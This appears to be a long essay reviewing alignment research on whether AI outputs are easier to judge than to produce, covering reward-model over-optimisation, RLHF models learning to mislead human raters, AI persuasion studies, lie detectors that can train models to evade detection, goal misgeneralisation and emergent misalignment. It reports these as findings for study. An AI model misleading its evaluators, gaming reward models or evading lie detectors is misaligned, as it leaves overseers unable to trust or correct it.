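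| What the judge assesses | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome already visible | Brown water comes out of the taps | Very little |
| An outcome described in words | A report forecasts clean water at twice the price | Weighing what matters, and noticing what the description omits |
| A plan before anyone carries it out | The AI proposes new treatment chemicals | Predicting what the chemicals will do to old pipes |
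| A delayed or hidden outcome | The water looks and tastes normal but contains lead | Knowing what to measure, and measuring it in time |

In most of Millidge's examples, the person judging can see the outcome or has a description of it. A child who isn't getting her way and a citizen who criticises the government are both reacting to something that has happened. When Millidge says people can tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good, he means a situation that has been described to them. A mathematical proof can be read in full, and so can the answer a reward model scores, although the answer may contain claims the judge cannot check.

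Overseeing a capable AI involves all four tasks, but the dispute with Yudkowsky is mainly about plans and hidden outcomes, because he argues that developers can't carry out a possibly lethal plan to see what happens. To judge the proposal for new chemicals, they would have to both understand corrosion and know that lead poisoning is bad. A judge of described outcomes could help if the description were accurate, but the AI that made the plan may also write the description.

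Millidge's examples are still relevant because developers can start with tasks whose outcomes are visible and reversible, and learn from them which predictions to trust. But the examples don't show that judging stays easy when nobody can see the outcome.

### Leike's evidence from everyday work

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended a view close to Millidge's in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people checked it, which saves effort only if research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He argued that evaluation is easier in most fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Employers assess their staff in far less time than the work takes. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the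 example of Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write its code, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works.

Leike also gives figures from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. For the most highly rated papers, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

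These figures show that reviewers pick up some real signal, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, which is not far below 77%. Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot. Leike claims only that reviewers can recognise a paper that belongs at the conference, and leaves open whether such papers advance science.

He also argues that if alignment research were not easier to evaluate than to produce, that would be bad news even without AI researchers, because a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it independently. This is a fair point against people who distrust AI research but expect human research to succeed. However, a human colleague is less likely than a misaligned AI to be hiding a flaw on purpose. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*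 also observes that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

Leike gives several exceptions to his principle. You can write your signature more easily than a clerk can tell whether it is genuine. Buyers of dietary supplements can't measure what is in them without a laboratory, and poor products often flood the market. Code may be no easier to check than to write if the checker won't run it for fear of sabotage. An AI could plant a flaw in another model by manipulating the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it.

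Leike is optimistic about judging, but he doesn't want to depend on a judge that generalises far. In ordinary RLHF, people rate a random sample of answers, so the reward model scores the same kind of answers it learned from. He thinks relying on the reward model for unfamiliar tasks without further checks would be "flying blind". He wants people, with AI help, to keep evaluating systems throughout their use. His case therefore supports Millidge's premise that judging is easier, but not the conclusion that a trained judge can be left to judge new situations on its own.

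### Wentworth's objection

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. If they were, people could safely delegate most work, including work on AI. Wentworth concludes the opposite from the things in his own house. A buyer can check a refrigerator's size and price, but it may have many flaws that are not obvious in the shop.

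He makes the same point about software. If a contractor delivers part of an app, the buyer can try it out but can't easily tell whether it has security holes. Tools exist for proving that code meets a formal specification, but writing the specification often takes as much work as writing the code. The Instagram example has this weakness too. Anyone can see that the photos load, but few people could tell whether the site leaks passwords.

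Wentworth thinks everyday experience misleads people because they tend to delegate work that they can check and that tolerates a lot of error. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes. He says almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried the death penalty.

One reply is that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. Another is that Wentworth argues against the claim that verification is easy, while his opponents claim only that it is easier than generation. For example, a refrigerator's owner may never notice some of its flaws, but probably couldn't have built a better one.

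The replies are convincing about everyday delegation, where flawed work is usually better than none, but less so about dangerous AI, which developers can also choose not to use. To make that choice, they need to know whether the system is safe enough, and the fact that judging safety is easier than building a safe system doesn't tell them that.

Wentworth made a related argument in the 2022 debate about training on human feedback. If developers train an AI on human approval, fix the problems they notice and repeat, the whole project depends on their ability to notice problems. Wentworth thinks people often can't tell where a problem occurred even in hindsight, and if so, repeating the process won't correct it. A more accurate reward model wouldn't remove this limit, because someone still has to recognise that it is more accurate.

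Developers can measure part of people's ability to judge a model's answers. Leike describes experiments in which researchers deliberately make answers slightly better or worse, then test whether people can tell the difference. This measures how well people detect the kinds of flaw the researchers thought of. Wentworth is mostly concerned about flaws they didn't think of, and he doesn't estimate how common those are.

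### When models check their own answers

Language models provide more direct evidence. A 2024 paper by Song, Zhang and colleagues, also called *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by judging its own work. The model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged them all. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the answers it rated highly with the accuracy of the whole set. If the model's judgements were worthless, the difference would be about zero.

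On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from almost every method of judging, even though they answered some questions correctly. In larger models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose with the computing power used in pretraining, at least for some methods. The results varied greatly by task, as these figures for the Qwen-2 family show.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Change after judging | Sudoku accuracy | Change after judging |
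|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | +0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | +0.3 points | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve. These puzzles had only 16 squares, so a checker only had to confirm that each row, column and block contained four different digits and that the given digits were unchanged. Most models still gained nothing, though the largest nearly tripled its accuracy, to about 26%. Even when a task is easy to check in theory, a model needs the skill to check it.

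The researchers also had models judge one another. Stronger judges improved the results more, but any given judge improved a stronger producer's results less, because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise much stronger models with weak judges. Another weakness was that models scoring their own answers out of ten most often gave a ten. Combining several ways of judging helped a little. For the 72-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, three methods gave gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately and 3.7 together.

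These models are old, and current ones would do much better on such puzzles. The study is therefore less useful for estimating the size of the gap today than for showing that it depends on the task and on the abilities of both judge and producer.

### Does the gap explain why reward models help?

Swamy and colleagues tested whether a generation-verification gap explains the success of RLHF. They used two methods to train models to summarise text, with the same human choices between summaries, starting model and training algorithm. In the first, they trained the policy directly on the choices. In the second, they trained a reward model on the choices, had the policy write 25 summaries of each text, and trained the policy to prefer the summary the reward model ranked highest over the one it ranked lowest. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the final summaries. The win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points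 higher with the reward model, whether the researchers used all the human data or only a fraction of it.

A much smaller reward model was nearly as good at picking out the best summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The researchers explain this with a maze. You can judge a route knowing only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk it you need to know which way to turn at every junction.

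If this explanation was right, the advantage of using a reward model should disappear on tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform. The researchers tried two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. In the other, the advantage vanished. There, they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. A perfect judge would have to know that person's summary, and anyone who knew it could perform the task by copying it.

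These tests are well designed because they could have shown the explanation to be wrong. They also help interpret a conjecture by Dong and colleagues, quoted by Millidge, that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with judges derived from a policy's own probabilities. The ordinary reward models were better at choosing among new summaries from models that had not produced the human data, but they were also better on familiar data, so their advantage may come from learning an easier task rather than from a special ability to generalise. Swamy and colleagues also suspect that neither policies nor reward models generalise very well to unfamiliar data. All of this evidence concerns summaries, which the judge can read in full.

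### Recognising facts and recalling them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish several kinds of generation-verification gap. A computational gap occurs when a solution takes less work to check than to find, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap occurs when someone can recognise great writing but can't produce it. They studied a third kind, the factual gap, in which a model can recognise a correct answer but can't supply it.

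Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a medicine that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight openly available models on ten sentences about each. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could supply the answer, accept it when someone proposed it, and reject a wrong one. Models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could supply them. In most models, the ability to supply the facts then caught up, though in one of the smaller models it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to supply the original answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and stayed at a higher level.

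This result, though about facts and not values, resembles Millidge's picture, in which judgement develops earlier and is more robust. In the next experiment, however, the models were better at producing than at judging. The researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones, but none of the new sentences stated that the old answers were wrong. The models soon gave the new answers and almost never the old ones, yet they still accepted both as correct. When standards of conduct change, a model might similarly follow a company's new rule in its own work but still approve work that breaks it.

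The pattern also appears in larger commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model checked both answers, it would accept only Alice's about 70% of the time, only Bob's about 2%, both 10% and neither 18%. More reasoning before answering didn't improve the model's overall accuracy at either giving scores or judging them.

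Such comparisons can overstate a judge's ability, because guessing works better on a yes-or-no question. A model that approves every answer scores 50% if half the answers are correct and 90% if nine in ten are. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a judge could get by always giving the more common verdict. This matters for safety, where harmful plans may be rare. If one plan in a thousand is disastrous, a judge that approves everything is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the disastrous plans.

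Their findings seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found almost no gain from judging on trivia. This may be partly because the models in the earlier study judged their own answers, while the wrong answers in the later study came from other sources. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to give that answer and then approve it. This is a concern when developers build the judge and the policy from the same model, because the judge may share the policy's mistakes and so fail to catch them.

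GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest version, declined to answer most questions about less documented facts, yet it still judged other people's answers to them. Millidge expects an unsure judge to reject what it doesn't know, but this model was cautious only when answering, so developers can't assume that a judge will be cautious.

### Help for a weaker judge

It is hard to confirm that a large program has no bugs, but often easy to confirm a particular bug once someone points it out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests that one AI could write the program while another lists possible bugs, leaving people the easier job of deciding which are real.

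William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI-written critiques in 2022. Leike reports that people with access to a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people without help. He calls this effect surprisingly strong, because the model was not superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people, but he suspects that the unaided reviewers may not have been very careful. The result also doesn't show how many flaws both groups missed.

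The same project compared how well a model could detect flawed answers with how well it could describe the flaws. A large difference would suggest that the model recognised problems it wasn't reporting. The difference was small, which Leike found encouraging, but it didn't shrink in larger models. The models were far weaker than today's and had little apparent reason to hide anything.

A critic that finds no more bugs has not shown that there are none. Someone who wants to hide a flaw can put all their effort into one place, while reviewers have to search everywhere. A defender of AI assistance asked Wentworth for an example of a software flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases, and he gave the unreliability of juries as a sign that they exist. The defender cited a contest in which programmers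 hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and said that lay people can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explains them. The defender added that people can confirm a real software flaw by exploiting it. That works for software running in isolation, but not for a plan that people consider too dangerous to carry out.

Debate before a human judge has a similar limit. Suppose one debater claims that a very large number is prime. The other may have good statistical evidence that it isn't, but if the judge insists on seeing a divisor, it could take too long to find one. Leike replies that people could learn how the statistical test works and accept its result. He concedes that an AI might have a reliable intuition that it can't give any evidence for. He would discard any work that depended on such an intuition, even though some of it would be correct.

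This could mean throwing away good work. Leike discusses an AI that predicts in detail how a drug will affect the body but can't explain its predictions. People could run trials, but these might not reveal side effects that take many years to appear. He accepts that his method would work badly there unless developers had a large enough margin of safety to learn from real outcomes. He thinks alignment research can tolerate such losses, because an AI that does research for its own developers isn't competing in a market. A company selling AI-designed drugs would find it harder to reject a promising drug just because nobody could explain why it was safe.

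## Does a judge stay accurate when it is optimised against?

Training an AI on a judge's scores makes the answers the judge scores highly more likely. The judge therefore has to be right about the answers it scores highest, which will tend to include the ones it overrates. This is more than a company needs when it wants to know whether one new drug is safe, because then the judge only has to be right about that drug.

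Suppose a judge rates 99.9% of ordinary city budget plans accurately and badly overrates the rest. If you show it one random plan, there is a 0.1% chance that it overrates that plan. If you generate 5,000 plans and carry out the one with the highest score, there is a 99% chance that the judge overrates at least one of them, and if the error is large enough, that is the plan you will carry out.

Millidge grants that a policy could find weak points like this in a reward model. The damage depends on what kinds of errors the judge makes and how strongly the policy is optimised for a high score.

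### When harder selection still helps

Suppose a judge gives an answer the score V + E, where V is the answer's true value and E is the judge's error. Suppose also that V and E are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a score of t then have an average true value of t/2, because value and error vary equally and so contribute equally to the score on average. For example, answers that score 4 have an average true value of 2.

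This judge's scores are exaggerated, but selecting from more answers still helps. The top-scoring answer has an average V of 1.09 when picked from 10 answers and 2.29 when picked from 1,000. With a perfect judge, the averages would be 1.54 and 3.24, so this judge achieves about 71% of the possible gain in both cases.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. For answers with a given score, the average true value V is the score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), where E is the judge's error and Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. If V had a variance of 1 and the errors had a variance of 4, an answer with a score of 5 would be worth 1 on average. Results would be worse than the scores, but harder selection would never make them worse. If real judges made errors of this kind, Millidge would have little to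 worry about.

### When the largest errors dominate

A normal distribution makes extreme values very rare. The chance that V exceeds 10 is less than one in 10^22. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve e^(−cx). If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, an extremely high score almost always results from an extreme error.

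The table below compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors that follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both have a variance of 3, and V is the same as before.

| Score | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The two judges' picks are indistinguishable in average quality at a score of 4, but at a score of 20 the second judge's picks are barely better than random ones.

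*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, as you raise the score that an answer has to reach, the average true value V of the answers that pass falls back to the average of all answers. The error in the score must be independent of V and heavy-tailed, with a tail slightly more regular than the definition of heavy-tailed requires, and the tail of V must be sufficiently lighter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper also proves that if the error is independent of V and its tail falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average value keeps rising without limit.

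To prevent such problems, developers rely on RLHF's usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, with distance measured as KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than it was under the starting model, and its units are called nats. Kwa and colleagues show that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Such a policy behaves almost as before but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. This part of the proof doesn't require independence. It shows only that such policies exist, and the paper leaves open whether training would find one.

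To test whether the conditions hold in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found little, though it covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Heavy-tailed error is therefore more a possible risk with future judges than a problem observed in those tested so far.

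Independence between error and value is the less plausible assumption. In an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a judge is exactly right about every answer whose true value V is below −1 or above 1, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the ordinary answers in between. A score of 10 then nearly always belongs to an ordinary answer with a large error, because answers truly worth 10 are far rarer than errors that large. The judge is unbiased and its errors have no heavy tails, yet however hard you select for high scores, the average V never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues think some link between error and value explains why harder optimisation made answers worse in earlier experiments.

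### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best known of those experiments. They measured over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy score so hard that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. This required the true value of a very large number of answers, and paying people to rate them all would have cost too much. The team used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human ratings. This model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the team used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models and scored the results with the large one.

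One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the small reward model scores highest is kept. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the original. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed the formula d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the reward model. The true reward is defined as 0 at the start.

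With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The first few answers bring most of the benefit. Beyond 147 answers, each extra one makes the expected result slightly worse, and at 24 million the expected result is only as good as the policy's first attempt. With reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b ln d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

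Independent normal errors can't produce such a fall, because under the t/2 rule more selection always helps a little. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, well past the point where extra length helps.

The coefficient b fell smoothly as reward models got larger, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This mildly eases Millidge's worry that a policy might be much more powerful than its judge, though the team tried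 only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately.

A developer who can see only the small reward model's score can't tell when the true reward peaks, because the score keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall. Finding the peak takes a separate, more trustworthy measurement. Developers can get one for answers that people can check, but not for the dangerous plans that concern Yudkowsky.

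One remedy is to periodically train a new reward model on the policy's latest answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds would add b × d × ln k to the true reward. If the new labels are accurate, this supports Leike's view that people should keep evaluating systems throughout their use.

### What later research changed

The models in that experiment are now old, and their coefficients are a poor guide to current systems. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall when developers train a policy directly on human choices, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

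The 2022 experiment found no clean rule for the effect of more data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence, the paper's theory is that the possible gain is roughly proportional to the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller. When K is smaller than ln M, the developer isn't using all the information in the judge, and when K is much larger, the policy can move beyond what the data support. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

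This growth is very slow. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the largest possible gain by only 41%.

The theory assumes that the values of different answers are unrelated, so a judge learns nothing about one answer from another. Millidge's case depends on a judge built on a language model applying what it has learned to new situations, so the experiments are a better test of his view. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model, then tested them on 128 new requests with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

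These judges generalised to new requests, but each further improvement took many times more data. The study used a model instead of human raters and didn't train the policies by full reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know whether the rule holds for human ratings and ordinary training.

### When people are the judge

In these studies of over-optimisation, the researchers used an AI model's verdicts in place of people's as the measure of true reward. A policy trained on people's ratings may also learn to exploit the raters' mistakes.

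*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with ordinary RLHF methods and never told them to mislead anyone. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 student programmers judged 250 tasks of each kind, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct decisions.

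| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved | People's error rate before | People's error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

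People approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the second case, the human judges made more errors than a coin toss would have. The researchers also looked at only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the general reward model, people accepted 46.7% of these wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it. They were also more often confident in their mistakes.

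The experiment reproduces the pattern in the pessimists' argument on a small scale. Training made the models better at convincing people, which raised their scores, but not better at what the developers wanted. This doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone, since selection for approval would have the same effect without intent. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the judges worked to a time limit without AI help. The people who set the correct answers for the reading task had no time limit, so careful readers could evidently do better. For programming, the researchers used the two simple tests in place of human ratings because the students tended to check programs in a similar way.

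More capable models may be harder for people to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments that included 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, usually of about 14 minutes, then rated it again. AI moved their opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. After about eight hours of coaching with the same AI they had competed against, they were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

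This experiment tested persuasion rather than oversight, since participants weren't checking anyone's work and changing your opinion on a policy isn't necessarily a mistake. But it does show that an AI can be more persuasive than the best human advocates, and a judge who talks to the AI whose work is under review would be exposed to that persuasion. If two AI systems debated before a human judge, both would have this ability, so the result doesn't show which side would win.

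The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Limiting how much an AI may say to its judges might help, although an AI as persuasive as a coached debating champion could still mislead them.

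### What caution gains and what it costs

Millidge proposes caution as a defence against such errors. Developers can be cautious about how far the policy moves, how many judges they use, or the scores themselves.

A limit on KL divergence stops the policy from moving far from the answers the judge was trained on. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It could keep the policy from passing the peak, but it didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit is also more restrictive when the best answer is unusual. If the starting policy would give an answer once in a million attempts, training it to always give that answer takes a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. The peak in the illustrative table is at 4 nats, so a limit set there would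 rule this out.

Developers can also cap the scores so that no single answer earns an enormous reward. This removes the danger from heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it may distort the goal. For example, if a trading system's rewards are capped in both directions, it is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for one just large enough to reach the cap.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In the first example above, choosing the best of 1,000 answers with one judge gave an average V of 2.29. Averaging the scores of four equally good judges with unrelated errors raises this to 2.90. But if half the variance of each judge's error is shared by all of them, four judges give 2.54, and adding more can't raise V above 2.65. Judges trained on the same human choices, or built from the same language model, are likely to share much of their error. Aouad and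 colleagues cite several papers in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, including one whose title says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A stricter rule uses the lowest score that any judge gives, or subtracts a penalty when the judges disagree. This protects against an answer that only one judge overrates, but it also rejects good answers that only one judge underrates. It doesn't correct an error that all the judges share. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, every judge may learn to favour length, and they will all confidently give a long, bad answer a high score. Each judge's estimate of its own uncertainty is based on the same data, so that estimate may be low even when the score is wrong.

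### Lie detectors in training

A method from the non-profit FAR.AI comes close to a direct test of Millidge's rule that a judge should score doubtful cases low. Researchers train a lie detector on a model's internal activations and use it when they collect preferences. In the standard version, a cheap judge rates most answers, and any that look deceptive go to a more reliable and more expensive judge. In a stricter version, every suspicious answer gets a low score. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a detector could make a model more honest or better at evading the detector, depending partly on the detector's accuracy and on how far training was allowed to move the model from its starting point.

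Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Each example paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one. The simulated cheap judge preferred an undetected lie to the truthful answer about 73% of the time, so training without a detector would have favoured lying. With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and 14% of answers from the largest.

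The improvement with size is encouraging for the optimists, because the detector became more accurate as the models grew. But when the detector missed more of the lies, larger reward models also learned the cheap judge's preference for lies better. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the larger final models were still more honest because they were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. Even so, 14% would still be a high rate for any system people had to rely on.

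The strict version worked about as well as the standard one when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, with undetected deception at roughly 10 to 20%. So in this setting, scoring suspicious answers low was a cheap and effective substitute for expert review. The researchers didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities, so we don't know whether it made them less useful.

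Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often the detector wrongly flagged honest answers when it was set to catch 90% of lies. After training on the same kind of data it was tested on, it flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. After training on other datasets, it flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. The strict rule would give all those honest answers a low score, so it could penalise far more of them on unfamiliar material, where Millidge's argument most needs caution.

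A reader could also recognise every lie in these experiments from the conversation, and the researchers knew in advance which answers were lies. Developers won't have that knowledge when nobody has noticed the deception. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance on programs from their own models, which had become misleading through ordinary training.

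## How skills and goals have transferred in trained models

Many of the arguments on both sides are about what training should be expected to produce. Researchers can also train a system, change its situation and record what carries over. If the system keeps its skills but no longer behaves as intended, the result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view, at least for that system and that change.

### The agent that ran past the coin

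In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin.

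This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would have shown a failure of capability instead. To tell these failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is a mechanism with no goal. A common version of the first makes the probability of each path proportional to e^R, so a path that earns 3 is about 7.4 times as likely as one that earns 1. If the first explanation fits the agent's paths better but the agent earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised.

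On every training level, running right led to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn than looking for the coin. No learner could have told from those levels alone whether its developers wanted it to run right or find the coin. The experiment therefore illustrates Yudkowsky's point that reward can teach a skill without determining the goal, although the researchers had designed the levels to make the goal ambiguous.

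In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means of opening chests, much as people evolved to like sugar.

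The CoinRun agent was trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which judges situations by estimating how much reward lies ahead and so helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. So the critic misgeneralised too, but differently from the actor. This is a small piece of evidence against Millidge's view, though a critic that learns only from points in a game has much less knowledge to draw on than a reward model built on a language model.

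### How varied training helped

CoinRun generates its levels at random, so the agent had trained on a wide variety of obstacles. This variety made its skills robust but not its goal, because the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test, and randomizing more levels increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

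Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger and larger area around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large, well after the corner had stopped being a reliable guide to where the cheese was.

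These results support the view that developers can fix such failures with better data. In CoinRun, two unusual levels in every hundred made a large difference. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to tell apart, and they could easily move the coin. Developers who don't suspect that a model has learned a substitute goal won't know what to vary, and they can't safely stage some of the situations that worry Yudkowsky.

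Another remedy, close to the caution Millidge recommends, is to let the agent ask for help when its surroundings are unfamiliar. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun. Asking a supervisor consistently improved the agent's results, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. They also found signs that this internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could not notice that the coin had been moved.

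The coin experiment is also limited as evidence about language models, because the coin agent lacked the ready-made concepts that Millidge's argument relies on. To test that argument, researchers need systems that know what good conduct is before anyone trains them to behave well or badly.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report such a test, first made public in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans, to praise Nazi ideas and to give harmful advice in reply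 to innocent questions. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

The researchers named this emergent misalignment and ran controls to find its cause. The effect did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the researchers suggest that the model picked up on the apparent intent behind it. They also trained models on number sequences full of figures such as 666 and 911, which another model had produced after being told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but the trained models still gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data.

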